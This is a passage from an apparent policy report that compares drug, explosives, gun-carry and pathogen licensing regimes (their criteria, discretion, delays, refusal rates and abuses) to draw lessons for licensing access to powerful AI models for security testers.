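So few revocations could mean that nearly all registrants behave well, or that DEA seldom checks. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) suggests that a lack of checking is at least part of the explanation. In April 2025 DEA had fewer than 700 investigators for over 1.9 million medical practitioners. It scheduled no routine investigations of practitioners because it lacked the staff,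 and relied mostly on complaints and tips.

DEA's checks on applications are also limited. Over three fiscal years, its computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals without human review, and officials could find no record that anyone had assessed the risk. Specialists reviewed another 672,000 applications, or roughly 2,800 a year for each of the 81 specialists in post in July 2025. For a new applicant, a specialist confirms the address and state licence, checks the Social Security number and searches three databases, generally with no second review.

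The auditors examined 300 registered practitioners and found that 297 had active state licences. Eight had arrests and probation on their state records, which should have led to a closer look, but DEA had referred only two of the eight to an investigator or supervisor. The auditors chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, so these proportions may not hold for all registrants. An earlier government review of 1.4 million registrants found 864 who might be ineligible or posed a higher risk of diverting drugs, including some listed as dead in official records.

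These results are better than DEA's level of effort would suggest, probably because DEA does not do most of the vetting. State medical boards have already checked that a doctor trained, passed examinations and stayed out of serious trouble. DEA mainly confirms that the board's licence is real and looks for drug offences. An AI licensing authority would have no such board for security testers, so it would have to create one or do the harder part of the vetting itself.

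Registration is cheap for most professionals. A doctor pays $888 for three years, and a researcher's fee is $296. The fees fund the whole programme and brought in over $1.8 billion between January 2022 and December 2024.

### Why sellers turn registered customers away

A pharmacy with a valid DEA registration may buy opioids, but no wholesaler has to sell them to it. Wholesalers are registrants too, and must keep drugs out of the illegal market. In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Pillard (2017) wrote for the appeals court in Washington that a wholesaler must run a system that identifies suspicious orders, and must report them to DEA. The wholesaler can then decline a suspicious order, or investigate it and ship only if it determines that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

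Masters sold medicines in bulk to pharmacies across the country. In 2008 DEA accused it of filling suspicious orders from "rogue Internet pharmacies". The following year, the company paid $500,000 to settle and built a monitoring system. For each drug, the software set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total from the previous six months. If a pharmacy's orders over 30 days exceeded that limit, the software held the latest one. It also held orders that came unusually often or broke the pharmacy's normal pattern.

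Masters' staff then had to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation and obtain a list of everything it had dispensed in the latest month. They also had to check its file for warning signs that colleagues had noticed on visits, such as several cars with out-of-state plates. If everything was consistent, they could ship the order.

On hundreds of occasions, staff neither reported a held order nor carried out the investigation. Sometimes they deleted an order, or reduced it until it no longer triggered the hold. DEA's administrative law judge still thought the company had substantially complied, because she believed it had to report only orders likely to end up on the black market. The head of DEA ruled that it takes far less evidence to make an order suspicious than to show that it is likely to end up there, so every held order was suspicious until someone dispelled the suspicion. The court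 upheld his decision to revoke the company's registration.

Such a low threshold flags innocent pharmacies. If one of a town's two pharmacies closes, its patients will move to the other, which will soon order more than it did in any of the past six months. The wholesaler can pay staff to investigate and then ship at its own risk, or it can refuse. If it refuses, it loses the profit on one order, but a pattern of mistaken approvals can put it out of business. Industry lawyers also complained that the duty was unclear, and Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, reports that the complaints continued after the ruling. A wholesaler unsure what the duty requires has reason to refuse even orders that are probably allowed.

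Settlements in 2022 made these limits stricter. The three largest American drug wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion to end thousands of opioid lawsuits by states and local governments. They also agreed to set purchase thresholds for each pharmacy and to pool their data, so that a pharmacy could not hide a large total by dividing its orders among them. The New York Times reported in March 2023 that pharmacists could not find out what their limits were, and that some were struggling to get medicines for pain, anxiety and attention deficit disorder. Secrecy makes it harder for a crooked pharmacy to order just below its threshold, but it also prevents honest pharmacies from planning around their limits or showing that they are too low.

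Pharmacists can refuse as well. A federal regulation makes the prescribing doctor responsible for a proper prescription but adds that "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist" who fills it. In the Texas case, DEA counted cash payments, patients who had travelled a long way and certain combinations of drugs as red flags. An uninsured cancer patient who pays cash and drives three hours to a specialist would raise two of these flags. The pharmacist can call the specialist and risk relying on the answer, or refuse by saying that the drug is out of stock.

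Some doctors refuse to write the prescription in the first place. For *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (2019), Lagisetty and colleagues had callers phone 194 Michigan clinics, posing as new patients who already took opioids for chronic pain. Although the callers gave no sign of misuse, staff at 79 clinics (about 41%) said their practitioners would not prescribe opioids to them. Fear of the DEA may be one reason, but such patients also take time, and some doctors doubt that the drugs help them.

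Licensing customers therefore does not stop sellers from refusing them if the sellers remain liable for what the customers do. Similarly, if Anthropic could lose its permission to operate because a licensed tester turned out to be a thief, it would have good reason to refuse small firms that the government had already approved. A duty to serve, like the one American law places on sellers of certain drug samples, would need to come with a limit on the provider's liability.

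The drug system lets wholesalers refuse sales because they see orders that DEA does not, and their reports let investigators combine information from the whole supply chain. Liability gives wholesalers a reason to watch those orders. If a law removed all liability from AI providers, it would remove much of their incentive to notice a licensee who had started to attack hospitals. A narrower law might protect providers from liability for deciding to serve a licensee, but not for failing to report warning signs afterwards.

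### A registration as a lever: assisted suicide in Oregon

Oregon allowed doctors to prescribe a lethal dose of medication to mentally competent, terminally ill patients who asked for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Physician-Assisted Suicide and the Controlled Substances Act*, it was still the only state to do so in 2001, when Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that assisting suicide was not a "legitimate medical purpose", which federal rules require for every prescription of a controlled drug. In the directive, which Justice Antonin Scalia quotes in his dissent, Ashcroft warned that prescribing for assisted suicide might make a doctor's registration inconsistent with the public interest. Doctors who followed state law could therefore have lost the power to prescribe ordinary painkillers.

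The previous administration had considered the same step. DEA's director had at first agreed that these prescriptions broke federal law, but Attorney General Janet Reno overruled him in 1998. The law-journal article *Gonzales v. Oregon* quotes Reno's conclusion that the Act did not authorise DEA to "displace the states as the primary regulators of the medical profession". Ashcroft had supported efforts to curtail assisted suicide when he was a senator. No change in the statute explains the reversal, so a doctor's position depended on who was Attorney General.

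In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. The Court noted that Ashcroft's rule did not apply the five factors that the Act requires for a decision about registration. The rule also treated the prescriptions as crimes, which the Court considered well beyond a power to register or deregister physicians. Scalia would have deferred to the Attorney General's reading of "public health and safety" under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so an Attorney General who issued such a rule today would have a weaker case.

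The published factors helped to protect Oregon's doctors, because the Court could check the rule against them. But before the Court ruled, the DEA director's first letter had already led the Oregon Medical Association to advise doctors not to write the prescriptions until the question was settled, although DEA had not revoked anyone's registration. If an AI licence covered "legitimate" security research or biology, an administration that disliked a field of research could likewise call it illegitimate, and cautious scientists might stop before any court had ruled.

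### One university's monopoly on research cannabis

From 1968 the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that American scientists could lawfully use in research, under a federal contract. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied to DEA in 2001 for permission to grow a second supply. His sponsor was a nonprofit that wanted to develop cannabis into a prescription medicine. DEA's administrative law judge concluded in 2007 that registering Craker would be in the public interest. The agency rejected her recommendation in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the rejection in 2013.

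DEA could do this because the law treats makers of Schedule I and II drugs differently from doctors. One factor in registering a maker is the need to prevent diversion by limiting the number of bulk makers to those that can produce an adequate supply under "adequately competitive conditions". DEA argued that Mississippi already supplied enough and that competition for the government contract was adequate. It also relied on a drug treaty that calls for government control of the cannabis supply. DEA could therefore refuse an entirely trustworthy applicant because the country already had a grower.

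The security argument has some merit, since one farm is easier to guard than ten. But the monopoly also gave the government influence over which studies took place, because a scientist who could not get the official cannabis had no other lawful American source. The wording of the licence undermined nondiscrimination, and would have done so even if every DEA official had been impartial. A similar clause in an AI law might require officials to keep the number of licensees small to reduce leaks. Early applicants would then have an advantage unrelated to how safe they were.

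DEA announced in 2016 that it would accept more growers, but did not approve the first until 2021, twenty years after Craker applied. Congress imposed deadlines in 2022. When DEA invites new growers, it now has 60 days from a complete application to approve it or request more information, and 30 days to decide once it receives that information. It must explain a denial in writing. The growers still need the government's written consent before each transfer or sale.

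### Faster research permits in 2025

Congress went further in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act, which permanently placed a large class of fentanyl-like drugs in Schedule I. Because that would have made the drugs harder to study, the law also created a quicker route for some research. Scientists qualify if the Food and Drug Administration has cleared the drug for investigational use, or if the health, defence or veterans department conducts or funds the work.

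A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research sends DEA a notice that names the substance and quantity and shows that the project and the scientist qualify. The scientist may begin 30 days later without waiting for approval. If the scientist has no such registration, the notice serves as an application, and DEA must either register the scientist or serve an order to show cause within 45 days. Officials can no longer block a registered scientist by doing nothing, as they could when a permit required their signature.

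If the government decides to treat applications to study one substance differently from others in the same schedule, the Act also requires it to publish the name of the substance, the process and criteria it will use, and how they differ from the usual ones. It must do so even if no one has applied. An AI law could use almost the same wording for any capability that officials wanted to treat as a special case.

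A privately funded chemist whose work has no investigational clearance must use the ordinary route instead of the quick one, even if her laboratory is as secure as one with a federal grant. Congress in effect let another agency's approval substitute for DEA's review, which saves time but again favours people with institutional backing.

### What happened when Congress removed a licence

Buprenorphine is an opioid that relieves craving and withdrawal in people addicted to stronger opioids. An ordinary DEA registration let a doctor prescribe it for pain, but under a law passed in 2000, prescribing it for addiction required an extra permission known as the X-waiver. Doctors had to complete eight hours of training and could treat only a limited number of patients, at first 30. In April 2021 the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians who treated no more than 30 patients. Congress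 abolished the waiver on 29 December 2022, and the number of clinicians who could prescribe buprenorphine for addiction rose from about 130,000 to nearly two million.

*Buprenorphine Dispensing after Elimination of the Waiver Requirement* (Chua et al., 2024) compared national pharmacy records from before and after the repeal. More clinicians prescribed the drug after the repeal, so the waiver had evidently discouraged some of them and caused a kind of wrongful refusal. But the number of patients receiving the drug hardly changed, at least in the first year.

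The comparison is limited because the repeal applied everywhere at once, so no state kept the old rule and could serve as a control. The change in 2021 had also already weakened the waiver, and new prescribers may take time to build a practice. Prescription counts do not measure how much of the drug reached the illegal market, so they cannot be used to judge what protection the waiver had provided.

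Congress replaced the waiver with a broader and weaker requirement. Nearly everyone who registers to prescribe controlled drugs must now have eight hours of training in addiction or a related subject, or hold a certificate in addiction medicine. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that applicants just tick a box to declare that they meet this requirement. All 14 DEA specialists its auditors interviewed confirmed that the agency asks for no documents unless an investigator later requests them.

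Pharmacies are one plausible reason why more prescribers did not mean more patients. *Pharmacy-related buprenorphine access barriers* (Kazerouni and colleagues, 2021) reports a telephone survey, conducted before the repeal, of 921 pharmacies in counties with many overdose deaths. About one in five said they would not dispense the drug, and the repeal did not require them to. It also left in place the wholesalers' duties, which apply to buprenorphine because it is a controlled drug. A pharmacy that began to serve the patients of several new prescribers would order more buprenorphine than in any recent month, the kind of order Masters' software was built to stop.

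## Explosives and gun-carry permits: licences the authority must grant

American drug law lets officials weigh "the public interest" before they register someone, but federal explosives law gives them almost no such discretion. They must license any applicant who meets a short list of conditions, even if they have misgivings about him. Mines, demolition firms and makers of fireworks and airbags all depend on explosives. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Implementation* (2005) put American use at more than 5 billion pounds a year.

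### What an applicant must show

Before 2003, people could buy explosives from a dealer in their own state without a federal permit. Congress ended this with the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) administers. According to ATF's *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003), from 24 May 2003 everyone who received explosives needed a federal licence or permit. Licences are for businesses that make, import or sell explosives, and permits are for those who only use them. A few exemptions remain, including one in the U.S. Code for up to fifty pounds of black powder for antique guns.

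Under the U.S. Code (2017), the Attorney General "shall issue" the licence if the applicant has business premises in a state, safe and secure storage, knowledge of the local explosives rules and no record of wilfully breaking explosives law. The applicant, its managers and the employees who will handle explosives must also not be barred from having them. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bars seven groups:

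- people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives
- unlawful users of controlled drugs, and people addicted to them
- people whom a court has found mentally unfit or who have been in a mental institution by commitment
- most foreigners who are not permanent residents
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- former citizens who renounced their citizenship

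None of these conditions depends on why the applicant wants explosives or how much good they will do with them. A farmer clearing tree stumps faces the same test as a national mining company. OpenAI, by contrast, considers how much an applicant can strengthen the wider security community.

Officials can check most of the conditions by looking at records or inspecting a building. ATF usually has to inspect the storage before it issues a licence. Managers send fingerprints and photographs, and the applicant names every employee who will handle explosives so that the FBI can check them against its records. ATF has 90 days to decide, up from 45 before Congress added the employee checks. If ATF misses the deadline, the applicant does not automatically get the licence.

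A rejected applicant gets written notice of the specific grounds and, on request, a hearing at a convenient location. The applicant then has 60 days after the hearing decision to take the case to a federal appeals court. An employee who fails the background check gets a separate document explaining the reason, how to have the disqualification lifted and how to appeal. The fee is at most $200 for three years.

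The Attorney General still has some discretion. He "may" revoke a licence for any violation, however small, and may also lift the bar on someone who would otherwise be ineligible. An official cannot use the second power to keep out a qualified person he dislikes, but he could favour one barred person over another. Delay is a problem here too. By September 2004, 453 people had asked for relief from the bar. The Inspector General found that the cases ATF had decided took more than 121 days on average, against a target of 74.

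### Two refusals in a year

ATF rarely refuses an explosives licence or permit. *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 8,955 active ones. ATF inspected 920 applicants that year, approved 723 and refused two. The other 195 abandoned or withdrew their applications. Some of them probably could tell from the published criteria that they would fail, so the number of refusals understates how many people the rules kept out.

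The background checks affect many more people. Stevens, in *Explosives Industry Webinar*, cites ATF licensing centre figures of about 140,000 employees who handle explosives, 25,000 managers and 75,000 checks a year. ATF's *Appeals of Background Checks* (2025) reports an average of 132 appeals a year, which suggests that few people think ATF has wrongly barred them, or at least that few think an appeal is worth the trouble. An appellant has 45 days to send fingerprints and certified copies of the relevant court records.

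The more serious complaint is delay. IME, the explosives makers' trade association, says checks can take up to six months. One reason is that the FBI unit responsible also checks gun buyers, and Stevens explains that it postpones explosives checks when gun sales surge. The law reduces the effect on workers by letting them handle explosives as soon as their employer has submitted their names, unless ATF objects.

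That rule reduces wrongful refusals but allows some wrongful approvals, which were a serious problem in the early years. The Inspector General found that the FBI had flagged 1,157 employees as possibly barred, but ATF had denied access to only 502 of them. The other 655 could still handle explosives because their cases were "pending", some for more than a year. One of them had over 20 arrests and at least three felony convictions. Fewer than 8% of licensed companies had reported hiring anyone new in almost two years, so ATF was probably failing to check many new workers.

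If the FBI finds a charge with no recorded outcome, ATF now writes to the employee. If the employee does not reply within 45 days, ATF tells the employer to keep that person away from explosives. Innocent workers whose local court kept poor records now bear part of the risk.

An employee's clearance also ends with the job, so even a blaster who has handled dynamite safely for twenty years needs a new check after changing employers. IME wants ATF to make clearances transferable. An AI licensing authority could avoid these repeat checks by giving each approved tester a credential that stays valid between jobs and recording the tester's employer separately.

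Even conditions this concrete leave room for inconsistency. One company told the Inspector General that an ATF inspector had cited it for storing explosives too close to a garage, which the inspector counted as an "inhabited building". Earlier inspectors had visited for almost 20 years without treating the garage as inhabited. A mandatory-issue licence prevents officials from adding grounds for refusal, but they still have to interpret the grounds the law sets out.

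An explosives seller may supply only people with a licence or permit, must keep records that include the buyer's intended use, and must report a theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it. The statute does not oblige a dealer to serve every licence holder. It also does not require dealers to investigate suspicious orders, the duty that makes drug wholesalers cautious, so a dealer has less reason than a drug wholesaler does to turn away a customer whom ATF has approved.

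### Licences for private buyers in Europe and Britain

Bomb-makers who cannot buy explosives can make them from *precursors*, ordinary chemicals with uses such as cleaning and gardening. The European Union (2019) forbids private individuals to have the most dangerous precursors above set concentrations, but lets each member country license some of them up to a higher limit. Officials have much more discretion over this licence than over the American one. They must consider "all relevant circumstances", including the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a weaker product would do. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate.

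Earlier European rules set no common criteria for licences, so a hobbyist with a clean record could get one in one country and be refused in another. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017) found that some countries granted a licence unless there was a reason not to, while others refused unless there was a reason to grant it. Refusal rates therefore differed greatly, though the Commission did not publish them. It knew of no country that recognised another's licences.

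The 2019 law added the common criteria but still lets countries choose a complete ban. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists eight EU countries with licensing regimes, several of which cover only a few substances, and sixteen with bans.

The test of need improves security. The Commission reported that alternatives existed for many, if not most, of the known legitimate uses, and that applications had fallen in some countries as people switched to them. In Britain, according to the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*, officials check the applicant's criminal record and health, and automatically refuse anyone whose stated use, such as unblocking a drain, has a safer alternative. This rule treats similar applicants the same way and keeps dangerous chemicals out of people's homes. An AI authority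 could similarly refuse access to a model with reduced safeguards for work that the public version does equally well, provided it tested the public version on that work first.

In the EU, professionals do not need a licence to buy chemicals that can be used to make explosives. The seller checks the buyer's identity, business and intended use, and may refuse the sale if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that use. The seller must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash. In 2015 a shop's report about a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycle race near Frankfurt.

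Britain tightened its own version after the 2017 bombings at Manchester Arena and Parsons Green. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023) says that businesses must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, record who their business customers are, and be satisfied that each purchase fits the customer's trade. The Home Office had also wanted to cap the concentrations that licence holders could buy, but dropped the idea after members of the public objected that a cap would burden people the department had already vetted, with no security benefit.

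Under both systems, a terrorist can pose as a professional, and attackers in Europe have obtained precursors that way. Some countries also used to let anyone buy certain precursors after registering with the seller, until the 2019 law removed that option. Investigators had repeatedly found that attackers registered under their real names, since a person who expects to die in an attack has little reason to hide from the police. Identity checks on AI users would have the same limit. They would deter people who fear being caught and stop people with a relevant record, but someone with a clean record and no plan to escape could still pass.

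### The fertiliser that needed no licence

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, killing 168 people. The main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. His accomplice Terry Nichols had bought about two tons of it from a farm cooperative in Kansas under a false name. Anyone could buy it, so a stricter explosives licence would not have stopped the purchase. The two men also used commercial explosives they had stolen from a quarry, the kind of theft storage inspections are meant to prevent.

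A licence for the fertiliser itself might not have stopped McVeigh either, because a background check would probably have cleared him. He was a citizen and a decorated army veteran with an honourable discharge and no criminal record. A sceptical official with discretion might have asked why a man without a farm needed so much fertiliser. But even without that discretion, a published rule could have required every buyer to prove that they had a farm or a business that used the product.

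The Safe Explosives Act left ammonium nitrate outside ATF's control. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of the fertiliser and screen them against the terrorist watchlist. The department proposed rules in 2011, and farm suppliers objected to the cost of checking so many ordinary customers. The department never completed the rules. The EU brought its restrictions on ammonium nitrate into the 2019 law.

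Tighter control of a dangerous product makes unlicensed substitutes more attractive, and open-weight models could be such a substitute for licensed AI. When a substitute chemical appears in the EU, the Commission can quickly require sellers to report suspicious sales by adding it to a list, but banning private individuals from buying it generally takes new legislation, which is slower. An AI law could likewise impose reporting duties soon after a new hazard is discovered, and use a slower, more public process to decide whether to require a licence.

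American law controls who may have explosives, but nobody needs a permit to read about bomb-making. Teaching it is a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, only if the teacher intends the information to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one. A licence for asking an AI model dangerous questions would therefore go further than explosives law, because it would restrict access to information even when nobody has a criminal purpose.

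### Who got a gun permit when officials could choose

The history of permits to carry a concealed handgun can show what a government gains or loses by giving up discretion. Explosives law offers no such comparison, because the government has had to license every qualified applicant since Congress created the federal licence in 1970. Most American states once let a sheriff, judge or police chief refuse a handgun permit to a qualified applicant. From the 1980s onwards, state after state switched to issuing a permit to everyone who met the listed criteria, usually a minimum age, a clean record and often some training.

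Discretion led to very different outcomes for similar applicants. California used to let each sheriff decide whether an applicant had "good cause" to carry a gun. In 2017, the state auditor compared three counties. Los Angeles County, with about ten million people, had roughly 200 active licences, while Sacramento County, with about a seventh of the population, had around 9,000. Both sheriffs applied the same state law, so the gap mostly reflected what each counted as good cause.

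It also gave officials something valuable to sell. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, issued few permits, and prosecutors accused Sheriff Laurie Smith of favouring donors and other well-connected people while leaving ordinary applications unprocessed. In November 2022, a few days after she resigned, a jury found her guilty of six counts of corruption and misconduct, most of them related to the permits.

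Alex Lichtenstein, a Brooklyn man, paid officers in the New York City police department's licensing division to approve his clients' gun licences. He boasted to an officer in 2016 that he had obtained 150 licences, for which he charged as much as $18,000 each. A federal judge later sentenced him to 32 months in prison. According to prosecutors, one client got a licence despite being the subject of several domestic violence complaints. Discretion made the city's system open to bribery as well as strict, so officers could refuse a harmless shopkeeper who lacked connections and approve a dangerous man who paid.

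An officer can also take a bribe to overlook a failed test under a mandatory system, but an auditor can find the wrongly granted licence by comparing the file with the list of requirements. That is harder when the standard is "good cause", because almost any decision looks defensible on paper. Officials and applicants might be even more tempted by bribery with AI licences, because early access to a powerful model can be worth far more to a company than a gun permit is to its owner.

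### The Supreme Court ends the test of special need

Brandon Koch and Robert Nash wanted unrestricted licences to carry handguns in New York State for self-defence. The law required "proper cause", which the state's courts took to mean a need beyond that of the general public. Officials gave both men only restricted licences, without finding either dangerous. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that this requirement violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms.

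The Court did not object in principle to licensing in the 43 states with mandatory systems, because those systems used "narrow, objective, and definite standards", a phrase from a case about permits for protest marches. But it warned that it might strike down even a mandatory system if long waits or very high fees kept ordinary people from getting a permit.

Striking down one vague test can leave officials with discretion under another. New York's law also required "good moral character" before the ruling, and the state kept that test afterwards. It added a definition, but the test still depends on an official's judgement. A federal appeals court refused to strike down the requirement as a whole, though it blocked a rule that applicants list their social media accounts.

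*Bruen* rests on a constitutional right to carry guns. There is no equivalent right to a hacking tool, so the decision does not require governments to use mandatory-issue licences for AI. The Court's warning about long waits and high fees is still relevant to an AI licence.

### Crime after states gave up discretion

The case for giving authorities discretion over gun-carry permits is that it may save lives, but the evidence is disputed. In *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (1997), John Lott and David Mustard compared counties across the United States from 1977 to 1992. They found that violent crime fell after states required authorities to grant permits to eligible applicants, presumably because criminals feared armed victims. They estimated that the remaining states could have prevented about 1,570 murders a year by adopting the same rule. In 2004 a National Research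 Council panel reviewed this and later work and concluded that the evidence could not establish an effect in either direction. One member dissented, arguing that the laws did seem to reduce murder.

In *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (2019), John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber used more years of data and a different method. They compared each of 33 states that adopted these laws with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mixture of states without such a law whose violent crime had followed nearly the same path before the change. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher in the real states than in the synthetic ones. In a state that would otherwise have 400 violent crimes per 100,000 people each year, that would mean roughly 50 to 60 more per 100,000. The estimate for murder alone was too uncertain to show whether the laws had an effect.

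The result depends on whether the twins show what would have happened otherwise. Few states kept discretion over permits for long, and they included unusual ones such as Hawaii and New York, where crime fell steeply in the 1990s for reasons that probably had little to do with permits. Donohue and his colleagues dropped the comparison states one at a time and got similar results. Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell still objected in a published comment that the estimates were sensitive to modelling choices, and Donohue's team defended its work in a reply.

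Later research has mostly supported the finding of harm. *Impact of Changes to Concealed-Carry Weapons Laws on Fatal and Nonfatal Violent Crime* (Doucette et al., 2023) also used synthetic comparisons and estimated that gun assaults rose by 9.5% in the first ten years. In 2023 the research organisation RAND gave its highest rating to the evidence that these laws increase homicides. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain, but there is now much stronger support for the claim that requiring authorities to grant permits increased crime than for the claim that it reduced crime.

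How the harm comes about matters for other kinds of licence. Permit holders as a group are rarely convicted of crimes, so the harm probably doesn't come only from dangerous people passing the test. In *More Guns, More Unintended Consequences* (2022), Donohue and three other researchers studied 47 large cities and found that violent crime with guns rose by 29% after the change. They also estimated that police solved a smaller share of violent crimes and that gun thefts rose by about 35%, although the theft figure was less certain. People who carry guns sometimes leave them in cars, where thieves find them, and police have to deal with the extra thefts and accidents.

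The studies therefore measure the combined effect of removing officials' discretion and having many more people carry guns in public. A sheriff who licensed 200 people in a county of ten million was refusing nearly everyone, rather than skilfully identifying the dangerous applicants. If that kept crime down, the benefit probably came mostly from how few people had permits. A government can keep a licence rare without discretion by publishing stricter conditions and applying them to everybody.

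The study by Doucette and colleagues gives some support to this approach. It found that gun assaults rose more where the new laws let people with convictions for violent misdemeanours, which are less serious than felonies, get a permit. Adding those convictions to the grounds for refusal would exclude a riskier group while still treating people with the same record alike. For AI, the equivalent grounds might be a recent conviction for computer crime or a proven breach of an earlier licence.

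The 13% to 15% figure cannot be applied to hacking or virology. More than 20 million Americans hold carry permits, according to a research centre that Lott founded, and the country has enough shootings for statisticians to detect a modest change. An AI licence might cover a few thousand organisations, and the worst outcome could be an attack that happens once or never. Ten years without an attack would be weak evidence that the criteria were strict enough. A provider can also cut off a licensee the same day, whereas a stolen pistol may circulate for decades.

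## Dangerous pathogens: security checks on named people

American controls on dangerous pathogens use a checklist much like the one for explosives, but also allow some of the discretion found in drug law. A laboratory needs a government registration, and each person with access to the pathogens needs a separate approval. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together, had 230 registered laboratories and 8,902 approved people.

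Congress first regulated access after a supplier's own vetting failed. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the case of Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. In May 1995 he ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to scientists. No law prevented this, but the supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed false information on a forged letterhead and gave his home address. The supplier shipped the vials four days after he ordered them. Its staff became suspicious only because Harris called to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

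Rules made under a 1996 law required laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed those pathogens and added checks on individuals.

### How a scientist gets access

A *select agent* is a microbe or toxin on a public list, such as Ebola virus, the plague bacterium or ricin. When deciding whether to list an agent that threatens human health, officials consider how badly it harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. They must review the list at least every two years, and they sometimes remove agents. In 2024, laboratories registered three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from animals, with the CDC more often than any other agent. By August 2026, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated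 online copy of its rules, no longer listed any of the three.

A laboratory applies by listing the agents, rooms and people involved and describing the work. It must also write plans for security, safety and emergencies, and inspectors visit before officials issue a certificate. The certificate covers one site and particular agents and activities for up to three years. Any change needs an amendment. Officials approved 960 amendments in 2024, and 551 of them revised the description of existing work or its attachments. An AI licence that covered only one project at a time would create similar paperwork.

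The laboratory then decides who has a "legitimate need" for access, in the words of the U.S. Code. Each person sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI for a *security risk assessment*, a search of electronic records. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the sources, including criminal and immigration records, military mental-health records, the FBI's classified databases and Canadian police data. Analysts use these records to decide whether the applicant is a "restricted person", and the CDC or the Agriculture Department then grants or denies access. An approval lasts up to three years, and the FBI gets an alert if the person is arrested during that time.

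The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines nine kinds of restricted person. Six closely match the bars in explosives law, such as those for a serious conviction, illegal drug use or commitment to a mental institution. The other three concern foreigners and terrorism. Explosives law bars most foreigners who are not permanent residents, while the pathogen law bars only those in the United States unlawfully or from a country that the State Department has designated a sponsor of terrorism, such as Iran. Permanent residents from such a country are exempt unless they act for its government. Members of terrorist organisations are also restricted.

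Officials must refuse a restricted person. They may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorist crimes, links to a violent organisation, or working for a foreign power. They may also refuse an applicant when this is "necessary to protect public health and safety", a test almost as open-ended as the "public interest" test in drug law. Officials therefore have discretion over the licence, although in practice they mostly apply the checklist.

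About half of the registered laboratories hold *Tier 1* agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, which pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. These laboratories must assess each person's suitability before allowing access and continue to assess it afterwards. Staff must have a way to report worrying behaviour in themselves or their colleagues. The laboratory needs at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they come. Anyone who works with smallpox without an escort needs a Top Secret clearance.

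Officials also approve each transfer of a select agent between laboratories. The recipient must have a registration that covers the agent, and a sender who has reason to believe the recipient lacks one can go to prison for up to five years. Laboratories do not have to share samples with registered recipients, so a qualified scientist may still depend on a colleague's goodwill. Holders of small amounts of some toxins, including up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin, need no registration. The government leaves vetting in these cases to the sender, who must record who the recipient is and why they need the toxin.

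Someone who is refused access has 180 days to appeal in writing, while a laboratory has 30. The department that made the decision hears the appeal, and the refusal stands in the meantime. If national security requires it, the department may consider evidence the applicant never sees. An applicant who loses can go to court.

### Eighteen refusals in a year

In 2024 the FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted persons, while the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, or about 234 approvals for every refusal. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious conviction, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental-health finding. All four people who appealed that year lost. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and recorded 500 restrictions, roughly 0.6% of assessments. The share of people restricted was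 higher, because many people were assessed several times.

As with explosives licences, the number of refusals excludes people who didn't apply because of the published criteria. Some who failed may not have been dangerous. The FBI disqualifies people who have used cannabis within the past year, even in states that have legalised it. It also tells foreigners that a work permit does not count as legal status, so a scientist with a permit may still be barred from the laboratory. Such rules can be applied evenly but have little to do with bioterrorism.

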